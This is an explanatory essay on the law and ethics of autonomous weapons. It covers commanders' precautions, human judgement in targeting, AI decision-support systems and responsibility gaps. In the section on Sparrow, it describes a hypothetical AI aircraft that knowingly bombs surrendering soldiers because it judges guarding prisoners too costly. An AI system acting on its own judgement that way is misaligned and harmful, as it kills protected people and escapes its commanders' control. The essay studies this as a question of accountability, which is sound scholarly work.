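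On this view, the brigade commander's attack on the bus began twenty-five minutes before the strike, when the bus was probably still on the main road. She could not assess a strike on that particular bus, so she had to assess every strike that might happen in the box during the forty minutes. She also had to allow for foreseeable changes, such as traffic leaving a damaged road. The ICRC counts each strike as a separate attack, so she could not normally justify civilian deaths in one strike by the military value of another. The ICRC makes an exception for strikes that belong together, such as several munitions used against the radars of a single air-defence system.

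In the ICRC's view, a mechanism that switches the munition off does not by itself satisfy the commander's duty to take precautions. Instructions she gives in advance are not enough either, because her duty to call off an unlawful attack continues after launch.

### Twenty minutes or twenty-four hours

How much a commander must do under the ICRC's reading depends on how large an area the weapon searches and for how long. Suppose the brigade can choose between two missions against enemy troop carriers. In the first, a munition searches 2 square kilometres for 20 minutes. In the second, a relay of munitions searches 200 square kilometres for 24 hours, with a fresh one taking over whenever another strikes or runs low on fuel. The second mission searches 100 times the area for 72 times as long, so its area multiplied by its duration is 7,200 times as large.

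To estimate how many civilian vehicles the sensors will scan, suppose each area starts with one for every two square kilometres, and six more arrive per hour on each road into it. The small area has one such road and the large one has twenty. Suppose also that the sensors scan each vehicle once and misidentify one in a thousand as a troop carrier.

| | Small mission | Large mission |
|---|---|---|
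| Civilian vehicles inside at the start | 1 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles arriving later | 2 | 2,880 |
| Total | 3 | 2,980 |
| Expected strikes on civilian vehicles | 0.003 | About 3 |
| Chance of at least one such strike | 0.3% | 95% |

The last row comes from the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the chance of misidentifying one vehicle and *N* is the number of vehicles. The formula assumes that the mistakes are independent, which is probably wrong. A sensor that confuses one bus with a troop carrier will tend to confuse every bus of that model, so a commander would learn more from knowing which bus models run in the area than from the average error rate.

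Even if the sensors never made a mistake, the commander would still have to think about where the real troop carriers might be. In the small area there may be one barn, which a patrol can check. The large area might contain 50 places where a troop carrier could park close to civilians, such as a school that is full at noon and empty at midnight. Considering each place at each hour of the day would give her 1,200 situations to assess. The military advantage also changes, since by the next morning the enemy column might be retreating, or out of fuel and trying to surrender.

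She could make the large mission manageable by adding limits, such as forbidding strikes within 500 metres of any building, if the munition can reliably obey that order, or restricting the munition to a stretch of road that her own troops have closed. The ICRC wants similar limits on area, duration, number of strikes and type of target. A Geneva Academy briefing calls for every attack to have boundaries in space and time, so that people can recognise changed circumstances and adjust. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, excerpted in the ICRC's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, requires systems to finish within the time and area that the commander intended, or to stop or ask an operator.

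The ICRC requires commanders to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" are lawful. Taken literally, this would rule out even the small mission, which still has a 0.3 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. No army could meet that requirement even with rifles. But elsewhere the ICRC refers to changes that are "reasonably foreseeable". With that qualification, its standard is workable and closer to its opponents' standard than the wording suggests.

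The bus mission covered 24 square kilometres for 40 minutes, which is 24 times the small mission and a three-hundredth of the large one. The commander would have estimated close to zero civilian traffic, because the map showed the road as closed. The crater made that estimate wrong, and no calculation based on the map could have corrected it.

### Discretion that nobody may hand over

Some scholars think no limits on area or time would be enough. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded a group that campaigns for robot arms control, argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that the law of armed conflict already implicitly requires human judgement. From this he derives a duty not to let a machine initiate lethal force unless a human has determined "in each and every case" that the force is legitimate.

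Part of the argument is that the rules of war need interpretation, whereas a computer can play chess because the rules settle every move. Under the ICRC's guidance, for example, whether civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting depends on how much harm they are likely to do, how directly, and whether they are acting for one side against the other. The ICRC's position paper gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he wants to sell them for his own gain but loses it for as long as he is helping the enemy, and a sensor might not be able to tell the difference.

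Better software may eventually tell such thieves apart, so Asaro adds an argument that does not depend on how well the software performs. A defendant's right to due process is partly a right to question the rules and to appeal to human understanding. Replacing the judge with a program would destroy that right, however accurate the program's verdicts were, and Asaro thinks the same is true of decisions to kill.

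The comparison with a trial is not very convincing, because nobody hears from an enemy soldier before shooting him. An artillery crew that shells a trench doesn't consider each man in it either, and the law allows this. If Asaro's requirement means that someone must consider every life, much of ordinary warfare would violate it. If it means only that someone must consider each attack, the brigade commander could say that she did so when she approved the launch. Those who wrote the law assumed that people would do the fighting, but that assumption doesn't prohibit the use of machines. Asaro's call for a treaty to establish the duty also suggests that states have not yet recognised it.

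In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, the Israeli legal scholars Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) find the usual reasons for keeping machines out of these decisions unsatisfying. They look for a firmer basis in administrative law, the branch of public law applied in the dockers' case. Lieblich (2016) sets out their alternative in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a talk to government experts in Geneva. Many modern wars pit a powerful state against an armed group in a territory whose own government cannot protect civilians. The attacking state decides what happens to these civilians much as a government does, so it should treat them as a government must treat anyone under its power.

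Officials with a discretionary power may not bind themselves in advance. Lieblich cites *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, an English case about investment grants. The ministry refused as a rule to pay grants for items costing less than £25. A company that had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders, at about £20 each, challenged the refusal and lost. The judges allowed the ministry to have a rule as long as it stayed willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

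Lieblich reads the treaty's "constant care" as a duty to keep exercising discretion up to the last moment before pulling the trigger. One reason is that respect for the person affected requires considering their particular case. The other is that nobody can foresee everything that will happen in a war, so decisions that people cannot adjust will turn out badly in the long run. The munition applied a rule about heat and shape and could not respond to anything new. When a bus turned up on a closed road, nobody was able to take that into account.

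The brigade commander might reply that she exercised her discretion before launch. Lieblich answers that if the commander cannot predict how the weapon will behave, she has not really decided what it will attack, and that a weapon she can predict exactly is too simple to meet the law's complex standards. The second objection is weak, because a simple weapon doesn't need to meet those standards by itself. If she sends it after tanks in an empty desert, she has already dealt with the risk to civilians by choosing the place.

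Lieblich has a better answer to the proposal that a weapon could stop and wait whenever a situation became too complex for it. Recognising complexity already takes judgement. The munition registered the bus as a match, so this safeguard would not have stopped it.

The theory is weakest as a description of existing law. Lieblich concedes that the rules of war do not directly mention administrative law, and that older authorities treated enemy civilians as part of the enemy. The theory also fits a bombing campaign over a failed state better than a battle between two armies, and the bus case is closer to the battle. It is an attractive way to interpret "constant care", but few states have adopted it.

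A newer version of the argument, in Shany and Shereshevsky's *Programmed to Obey* (2025), starts from the fact that the law permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them. They value the human capacity to do more than the law requires, and they object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules better than people do. An officer might spare a truckload of exhausted enemy soldiers heading home, though she could lawfully kill them. An autonomous weapon would strike the truck if it matched the target profile. This is a good reason to want people involved, but it is hard to base a legal duty on mercy that the law leaves optional.

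### A judgement made before launch

The opposing reading starts from the premise that weapons have no duties. The Pentagon's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015, updated July 2023) places the duties of distinction and proportionality on persons. Weapons do not have to make legal determinations, so a munition's inability to make them is no objection to it. The manual adds that a person who uses a more autonomous weapon may have to take more precautions, such as monitoring it or having it deactivate after a set time.

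The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt takes the same view. Schmitt's 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch, which had called for a ban on "killer robots", opens with the line "A sword is never a killer, it is a tool in the killer's hands." In a longer article, Schmitt and the Army lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher set out what the person using the weapon must do.

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the loop*, argue that the law requires attackers to be reasonable and to take feasible precautions, but doesn't demand perfection from people or machines. The commander judges proportionality when she decides to launch the weapon into a particular environment, when she sets its limits, or when she changes them by radio during the mission. A commander who reasonably relies on a tested system has therefore exercised judgement, and she remains fully responsible for it.

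American forces already use a computerised method to estimate how many civilians a strike will harm, from factors such as the weapon's blast and the construction of nearby buildings. The estimate determines how senior the officer approving the strike must be, and that officer still has to weigh the harm against the military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher think that a weapon could make this estimate, but they doubt that machines will soon be able to assess military advantage, which depends on the state of the battle. Destroying a headquarters, for instance, is worth more at the start of a war than when the enemy is close to defeat.

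Instead, a person could set the weapon's limit on civilian deaths in advance. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that accepting one civilian death to destroy an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. The limit would have to be either very cautious or adjustable, and later systems might raise it for a concentration of tanks or lower it for a tank driving away from the front. Putting a number on a life this way is unpleasant, but a human has still made the judgement, and anyone can examine the number afterwards. However, the commander has not made that judgement if the manufacturer chose the number and she never looked at it.

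This reading still sets strict limits. If an ordinary drone could first check the area and improve identification, an army that can spare one must use it. Commanders may not use an autonomous weapon if another available weapon would do the job with less harm to civilians and no serious extra risk to its operators. Schmitt and Thurnher say that a weapon that cannot tell military from civilian traffic would be unlawful on a road that carries both. The brigade commander would probably lose under their reading too, if she should have expected traffic.

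The two American positions differ slightly on targets whose status is doubtful. For Schmitt and Thurnher, the attacker must hold back if the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. According to the Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual*, the 2023 update requires "commanders and other decision-makers" to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A target profile can include a high threshold for a match, but only a person can decide whether the threshold is high enough for a particular road.

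### How late, and how specific?

Both sides agree that the munition cannot have legal duties and that a person must make a judgement before launch. They disagree about how late in the process a person must still be making judgements, and how specific those judgements must be.

These positions differ on the altered version of the bus case, in which the brigade had made its checks and the driver went round the barrier anyway. Schmitt and Thurnher would presumably find the attack lawful, because the commander took reasonable care. Under the ICRC's reading, the result depends on whether she could reasonably have foreseen such a driver. Lieblich and Asaro would find it unlawful, even if the munition had hit a troop carrier, because no person considered that vehicle before the weapon struck it.

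Lieblich's phrase about pulling the trigger is hard to apply here, because it is unclear whether someone pulls the trigger by launching the munition or whether nobody has pulled it until the munition dives. A howitzer shell may also be in the air for a minute, during which nobody can reconsider, but the gun crew knows where it will land and roughly what was there a minute ago. The commander's knowledge of the valley becomes more outdated the longer the munition flies, and vaguer the larger the area it covers. Sending it over two square kilometres for twenty minutes is not very different from a long artillery mission, but sending it over two hundred for twenty-four hours is more like laying a mobile minefield.

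The treaty's text best supports a position between the two sides. It requires people to judge the attack when they plan and decide upon it, and to do everything feasible to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which suggests that they must have in mind particular objectives, or at least a narrow class of them. It does not clearly require a second human judgement at the last moment. But it does require the attacker to cancel if it "becomes apparent" that the target is wrong, and nobody can notice this unless someone is watching. The ICRC's view that the rules may require a different weapon is persuasive, because otherwise an army could escape the duty to cancel by buying weapons without a radio link.

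The commander's duty to verify targets looks like a see-to-it duty, which she may perform through scouts, cameras or sensors if they are good enough. Deciding how many civilian deaths would be excessive is closer to a duty of personal performance. She may decide it early and express it as a number, but somebody with authority over the attack has to decide it. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler writes that a commander who authorises a system within set limits has "delegated execution" but not responsibility. This fits the small mission well, but in the large one the commander would also delegate much of the decision about what to attack, because she could not have thought about most of the strikes.

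### The officer who only ratifies

A decision-support system seems to avoid this problem, because an officer approves each strike at the time and knows which vehicle it will hit. If the officer is really judging, the judgement is late and specific enough to satisfy both Lieblich and Asaro. But Asaro wrote in 2012 that an untrained person who confirms targets from a stream on a screen, without the time or information to think, "may be no better than an automaton".

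The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such an officer a "human rubber stamp". It says that a computer's output may inform a legal determination but must not replace it, and that the officer must consider all the information reasonably available, not just the output. The ICRC does not want armies to give up these systems, which may help officers choose less destructive weapons. An army could also build systems specifically to track where civilians are and warn its forces.

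Suppose a system recommends 40 targets an hour to one officer, who needs four minutes to watch the drone footage of each. He can check only 15 an hour. If he approves the other 25 unseen, he might say that checking them was not feasible. But his superiors set the pace, and an army should not be able to make a precaution unfeasible by working too fast, or by choosing a weapon that nobody can recall. The officer could approve only the 15 he has checked, or ask for more staff. In an emergency, such as a barrage of incoming missiles, the law might accept a quicker check.

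The duty to check also applies to different parts of the system's work. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) uses the reported Israeli systems "Lavender" and "Where's Daddy?" to divide that work into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. For the bus, these stages would be deciding that enemy troop carriers are lawful targets, deciding which features identify a troop carrier, and finding a vehicle with those features on the valley road. An officer who looks only at the final location on the map can catch a mistake about location but will probably miss one in the features, which somebody else may have chosen months earlier.

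Proportionality is harder to check this way, because no footage shows whether a number of deaths is excessive. In *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting*, Dorsey (2026), a legal scholar at Utrecht University, traces the use of numbers in targeting from the Vietnam War to current AI systems. Dorsey argues that over-reliance on computer models may displace the qualitative judgement that the proportionality rule requires, and may make civilian harm seem normal. If a system estimates that a strike will kill four civilians and the army's usual limit is five, an officer may feel that the legal question is settled. But the limit reflects somebody's view of what is usually acceptable, so it cannot settle whether four deaths are excessive for this target, which may be a single truck.

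These systems may also change what courts expect of a reasonable commander. In *Deciding under algorithms*, Geairon (2026) argues that they leave the rules on attacks unchanged but alter what counts as foreseeable harm, especially to water, power and other services in cities. If the software warns that bombing a substation will stop the pumps at a hospital, a commander cannot claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The danger is that officers will treat harm as unforeseeable whenever the software does not flag it. A reasonable commander would know, or at least ask, what the model leaves out.

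A court would find it difficult to prove that an officer approved a recommendation without exercising judgement. People tend to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, and an officer who does so may sincerely believe that he has exercised judgement. A log can show that he opened the file and spent ninety seconds on it, but not what he was thinking. But if he approved a strike on the bus while the footage showed a row of passenger windows, the court would have good evidence that he either did not look or did not care.

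## If a machine kills unlawfully, does anyone answer for it?

An officer who approves a strike while the footage shows a row of passenger windows can be blamed for the deaths. But nobody was watching any footage when the munition hit the bus. Philosophers fear that such deaths will fall into an accountability gap, which many of them call a responsibility gap. This means that holding anyone accountable for a wrongful harm would be unjust or legally impossible. The moral and legal gaps need separate treatment because a commander may deserve blame even if a court has no charge to bring, and an army may punish a sergeant who doesn't deserve blame.

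### From stranded lifts to killer robots

The general idea comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. On his account, an operating manual transfers control of a machine from the maker to the user by specifying what the machine will do. If a candle used in the normal way burns down the house, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is. No manual can specify the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The makers could not have predicted this. Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines, and that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot cover them.

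The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned this idea into an argument against a kind of weapon. He imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It makes no mistake. It knows that they are surrendering and kills them anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

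1. An army fights justly only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot justly answer for what the weapon decides, because they could neither predict nor control it.
3. The commander cannot, because her orders influence the weapon's decision without determining it.
4. The weapon cannot, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to send such a weapon to war.

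Sparrow does not apply this to the autonomous weapons of 2007, which he accepts were like long-range artillery. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if it does. The munition that hit the bus compared heat readings with a stored profile, so it is probably comparable to artillery too.

His argument is about a machine that acts on something like its own beliefs and aims. He compares it to a child soldier, who is too independent for the adults giving orders to control, but too immature to bear full blame. AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks are now closer to such a machine than any weapon was when he wrote.

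### Does a just war need someone to blame?

Sparrow defends his first premise partly on grounds of respect. He argues that we treat enemy soldiers like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also gives a practical reason, which is that courts cannot enforce the laws of war if they can't identify anyone to prosecute. He allows for accidents in which nobody is at fault, so a weapon fails his test only if it is typically impossible to hold people responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks this is also part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

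The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller deny that a death with nobody to blame is always a moral problem. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) reports their argument that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would also accept blameless failures from machines that fail as rarely as technology allows and keep down the risk to each person affected. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but what it means for AI is exactly what is in dispute. The comparison is also weaker in war, because people who cross bridges benefit from them, while the bus passengers got nothing from the munition except the risk.

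Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that writers such as Matthias and Sparrow have looked at only one gap out of four. Each can be applied to the bus:

- A culpability gap exists if nobody deserves blame for the strike.
- A moral accountability gap exists if the people involved cannot explain, to one another or to the families, why the weapon did what it did.
- A public accountability gap exists if officials cannot explain it to parliament or the press, for example because a private contractor refuses to disclose how the software works.
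- An active responsibility gap exists before anything goes wrong, if the people who build or use the weapon don't recognise their duties or cannot fulfil them. One of the authors' examples is soldiers who know that they must use a new weapon lawfully but lack the training, or give in to pressure from their superiors.

Sparrow's remark about relatives does not distinguish between the first two. An inquiry into the bus might find nobody at fault and still give the families a complete account of the crater, the old map and the infrared sensor. It might also find that an officer was reckless without being able to explain why the software classified the bus as it did. The first premise is convincing as a demand for explanation, because an army that cannot say why it killed people cannot show that it took their lives seriously. It is less convincing as a demand for blame, because Sparrow already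 accepts that some wartime deaths are nobody's fault.

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of the gap either. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

An explanation may not satisfy the families. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, the legal scholar John Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment. He expects robots to cause more harm as they do more, but usually neither they nor their makers will deserve retribution. The result is a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but there is nobody they could rightly punish. He cites experiments by Carlsmith and Darley in which people who said they favoured deterrence in fact punished according to what offenders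 deserved.

Danaher describes a mismatch between people's desire to punish someone for harm a robot causes and the lack of anyone who deserves the punishment. He worries that they will resolve it by finding a scapegoat, though he leaves military cases aside and does not object to robots. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies that the origins of the intuitions behind the desire to punish give us reason to doubt them. But even if those intuitions are unreliable, an army facing an angry public would still be tempted to offer it a scapegoat.

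### The makers and the machine

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing programmers. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the people who used it anyway took on the responsibility. And if the weapon learns from experience, blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The warning is a good excuse if it was specific. The comparison with parents is weaker, because programmers, unlike parents, build to a military specification and sell the result to an army as a weapon.

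The Australian philosopher Seumas Miller offers a way to include a weapon's makers among those responsible. He treats collective responsibility as joint responsibility, shared by individuals who each contribute to a result they pursue together. In one of his examples, a mortar squad knocks out the enemy's guns, aircraft bomb positions and infantry take the ground. Each group performs a joint action, and together they win the battle, so all of them share responsibility for winning it. Similarly, if people in an institution design, buy, approve and launch a weapon, they may be jointly responsible for the deaths it causes, even though none of them controlled the whole process.

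Danaher thinks that spreading blame over a large team leaves each member with too little to match the harm. This treats blame as a fixed quantity to be divided, but if ten people knowingly push an occupied car off a cliff, each of them is fully guilty of murder. With a weapon, however, the engineer who trained the munition's sensor, the official who approved the test report and the staff officer who trusted the map may each have been slightly careless without knowing about the others. Miller's account works best where an institution connects such people, so that the engineer knows where the army will use the sensor and the staff officer knows what causes it to make errors. It works badly for a programmer whose image-recognition code, written for a crop-monitoring drone, ended up in a weapon.

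Sparrow argues that we could hold the machine itself responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering we take seriously. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if we would feel we had wronged the robot if it turned out to be innocent. If a robot could suffer in that way, sending it to war would not spare anyone, because its death would matter as much as a soldier's. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that the lack of anyone to punish may be part of what horrifies people about these weapons. Danaher worries that, because people readily attribute human qualities to robots, a company could design its products to attract blame that its own managers deserve.

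### What a commander controls

Most replies to Sparrow concern the commander. Sparrow thinks the comparison with artillery fails once a weapon chooses its own targets. Physics determines where a stray shell lands, but a weapon that chooses may do something its orders neither required nor ruled out. Blaming the officer who sent it becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of the decisions.

Schieman answers in *The Soldier's Share* that commanders have always been to blame for choices that others made. During the Iraq War, American private Steven Green and other soldiers raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. Green had said at a combat-stress screening that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and had listed this on the form as his only interest. He had also told a chaplain and his battalion commander. Schieman argues that Green's superiors were at fault for keeping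 him under arms, that they would have been at fault even if he had never killed anyone, and that his guilt did not reduce theirs.

Schieman considers an autonomous weapon a sophisticated tool and blames a commander who fields one that is unfit for the job. His model is Captor, an American naval mine from the 1970s that listened for Soviet submarines and released a torpedo at them. Captor must have carried some risk of mistaking one vessel for another, because every system has an error rate, but the Navy could manage that risk by choosing where and when to lay the mines.

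He thinks more capable weapons should have a status like teenagers, whom the law lets do some things but not others until they mature. Armies should err toward underestimating a weapon's moral abilities, and allow it less freedom than it could technically handle.

Schieman answers the objection that this is unfair to commanders with "so much the worse for fairness." That concedes too much, because Sparrow's premise requires someone who can *justly* answer for the killing. Green's case supports a narrower conclusion. His superiors deserved blame because they had vivid warnings about him in particular, and a commander with a similar warning about a weapon would deserve it too. The case does not establish whether a commander deserves blame when a weapon passes its tests and then does something nobody has seen before.

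The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues against the claim that the commander lacks control. Under his strict definition, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. If she orders a reliable drone to bomb a certain building at noon, she controls whether the building is bombed. If she orders it to patrol a region and attack any legitimate target, she does not control whether it hits a particular truck, since it might have attacked another truck or none if traffic had been slightly different. But she does control whether there is a drone in the region that may attack something, which Himmelreich calls a probabilistic outcome.

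He compares her to a killer with two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer cannot control which captive dies, yet he is plainly responsible. The comparison is imperfect because the killer knows that someone will die, while the commander's drone may return without firing. Her control over the odds amounts to little more than control over the launch. That may be enough to hold her responsible, though, if she answers for launching a weapon with that risk.

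Himmelreich accepts this limit. Three claims cannot all be true: that the commander does not control the particular strike, that responsibility requires control, and that she is responsible for the particular strike. He rejects the third. Other philosophers keep it, either by defining control more loosely or by arguing that people can be responsible for things they didn't control if those things result from a choice they did control.

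A commander must also have been able to foresee the harm. A measured error rate or a known weakness is a much better basis for blame than the general knowledge that weapons make mistakes, which Himmelreich thinks is usually enough to make the harm foreseeable. People know that something may go wrong in almost everything they do, so his standard would make commanders responsible for every surprise.

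In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high rank could fill the gap by agreeing to accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a related proposal in 2022, with safeguards to keep the arrangement fair. Such an agreement would give the victims' families someone to question. It would not obviously make that person blameworthy, just as a mother who agrees to pay for windows her son broke is not to blame for breaking them.

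Bartek Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, doubts that the safeguards would work given the incentives in real armies. They might fail because a colonel who wants to become a general can hardly refuse to sign, and the generals who would later have to enforce that commitment may have bought the weapon. Accepting responsibility means little unless people can decline it without harming their careers and someone outside the chain of command can enforce it.

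### Two errors in a hundred

Suppose a commander deploys an autonomous drone system that hunts rocket launchers mounted on lorries. She knows from its tests that, on average, 2 in every 100 strikes hit something else because the system misidentifies the target. Over six weeks it makes 100 strikes. The 31st destroys an unoccupied farm lorry carrying irrigation pipes. The 78th destroys a van with rolled carpets on the roof and kills the family of five inside.

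Each strike had a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 strikes was 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. When she approved the campaign, she could therefore be fairly confident that it would hit something it shouldn't, without knowing what.

She should first have asked what the "2 in 100" referred to. Suppose the engineers meant that the sensor mistakes 2 of every 100 *civilian lorries and vans* for launchers and recognises 98 of every 100 launchers. In a district with 1,000 such civilian vehicles and 50 launchers, the system would attack 20 civilian vehicles and 49 launchers, so 29 per cent of its strikes would be wrong. A commander who approved the system without knowing what the figure measured would be at fault even if she was lucky.

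If she did understand the figure, whether she deserves blame depends on why she accepted the risk. The risk could be justified, and she would not deserve blame for taking it, if the launchers were firing into a city every night, her other weapons were less accurate, and she kept the drones away from villages. She would deserve blame if she had a weapon with an operator who could check each lorry, but chose the drones because they needed fewer staff.

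The first error changes her position if the log showed that the sensor had taken pipes for launch tubes, because she had then learned that it would probably make the same mistake about anything long and round on top of a vehicle. She could have required an operator to confirm such targets. If she read the report and carried on as before, she was no longer relying on a 2 per cent error rate, because the risk was far higher for a van carrying carpets. She would have learned nothing new from a random error, such as one caused by a speck of dirt on a lens, because she already knew that the system sometimes fails.

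Another commander who made exactly the same decisions, but whose 78th strike hit another empty lorry, would have taken the same risk, so it is hard to see why either should deserve more blame. Himmelreich's account implies that they are equally to blame, since both controlled the same probabilistic outcome. But the first commander has to explain to a grandmother why five members of her family are dead, and it would be grotesque to tell the grandmother that the army answers only for the probability of such deaths.

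She therefore seems to answer for both the risk and the deaths, in different ways. She deserves blame for taking the risk only if it was unjustified or she ignored what the first error had shown. Even if the risk was justified, she has a duty to explain the deaths, apologise for them and see that the army compensates the relatives. Himmelreich similarly argues that if the climber and a ranger die in a mountain rescue, the leader who sent the team must answer for that decision, though she may have done nothing wrong.

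This defeats Sparrow's argument about weapons that merely make mistakes, which he had mostly exempted. It is less convincing for the aircraft that knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers. Himmelreich would also treat that as a risk the commander took. But nobody has measured how often such a machine would decide to do this, and if nobody can, the commander has no estimate of the risk to weigh. Still, a commander who launches a weapon without any idea of how it might misbehave seems to deserve blame for that alone.

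### Intent, recklessness and the courts

A court could reach a different result, because most war crimes require a guilty mind. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains how the main treaties differ. Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully" if death or serious injury results. The Rome Statute requires that the attacker act "intentionally", but does not require that anyone die. The table applies both standards to the strike on the van.

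| The commander's state of mind | Example | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | She wanted to kill civilians | Covered | Covered |
| Virtual certainty | She knew this strike would hit a family | Covered | Covered |
| Recklessness | She read the report on the pipes and took the risk anyway | Covered, according to the ICRC and international tribunals | Disputed; many scholars say it is not |
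| Negligence | She should have read the report but didn't | Not covered | Not covered |
| Accident | Nobody could have foreseen the error | Not covered | Not covered |

A prosecutor would struggle to prove intent by adding up the strikes. Over 200 strikes, the chance of at least one error rises to about 98 per cent, so a commander who planned that many could be virtually certain that something would go wrong. But the crime is directing an attack at civilians, and she directed every attack at launchers. Any general who orders months of shelling is also virtually certain that some shells will kill civilians. If that were enough for intent, almost every long campaign would be a war crime.

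The result at the International Criminal Court may depend on *dolus eventualis*, a kind of intent in continental European law in which a person foresees a harmful result and accepts that it may happen. Bo has examined elsewhere whether the Rome Statute allows it. If it does, the court could convict a commander who accepted a high probability that the drones would attack civilians. A 2 per cent error rate is not a high probability, but the drones' known tendency to misidentify pipes might create one on a road full of loaded farm vehicles.

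Failing to check a target breaks the rules on precautions in the law of armed conflict, but the treaties do not make that failure a war crime in itself. A court may treat it as evidence of intent. Bo and colleagues also suggest that weapons manuals could help to prove what a user knew. If the reviewers had approved the drones only for open desert, a prosecutor could use that limit as evidence against a commander who sent them over farmland. Command responsibility has a lower standard of knowledge, but it is doubtful whether it extends to machines. An engineer would be even harder to convict, because the Rome Statute punishes people who help with a crime only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it.

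The same gap in accountability can arise without autonomous weapons. On 29 August 2021, American officers watched a white car in Kabul for hours, mistook its driver for a terrorist, and killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children, with a drone missile. A Pentagon investigation found mistakes but no violation of the law, and nobody was punished. Machines may make such cases more common because they add people, and chances for honest misunderstanding, between the decision and the death.

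States could narrow the gap by making it a crime to use a weapon recklessly. Bo and colleagues report that some states already punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, that others treat carelessness as a disciplinary offence, and that in the United States ordinary laws on causing death might apply. A recklessness offence would cover the commander who ignored the report on the pipes, and it would give other commanders a reason to read their own reports. It would not cover those who trusted the machine too much to notice the risk, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. A negligence offence could cover them, but a court would first need to know how a careful commander uses such a system, and few armies have enough experience to say.

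### What the state owes

The state can also be held responsible under international law. This avoids having to find a single culprit, because a state answers for the acts and omissions of all its agents, including the officials who tested and bought the weapon. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Bo and colleagues think state responsibility suits autonomous weapons because complying with the law of war is a collective task.

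The family's relatives might still get nothing. State responsibility requires a breach of the law, and a commander's reasonable mistake may not be a breach if the commander took every feasible precaution. Bo and colleagues say it is unsettled which unintended harms count as breaches. It may also be unclear whether the state is responsible for a private software firm's errors. The relatives usually cannot bring an international claim themselves, so they depend on their own government to bring one, and it may have other priorities at the end of a war.

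The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a remedy in *War Torts* (2016). Domestic legal systems have both criminal law and tort law, but the law of war has developed punishment for wrongdoers much further than compensation for victims. Crootof would make states liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even when nobody intended the violations. In a later article she extended the idea to all weapons, and to harm that the law of war permits. The later version would help the relatives most, because they would not have to prove that the commander had broken any rule.

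Having to pay for every mistake would also give defence ministries a reason to fix the sensor. How strong a reason would depend on the amount, since a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost. States would also have to agree to the scheme before anyone could claim under it. Money would not close the culpability gap either. But an army that has to pay would need to find out what happened, and that would help provide the explanation the relatives are owed.

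### The person nearest the machine

Pressure to find someone responsible creates the opposite danger. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

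One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control of an otherwise working aircraft. They made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them when their speed readings were unreliable.

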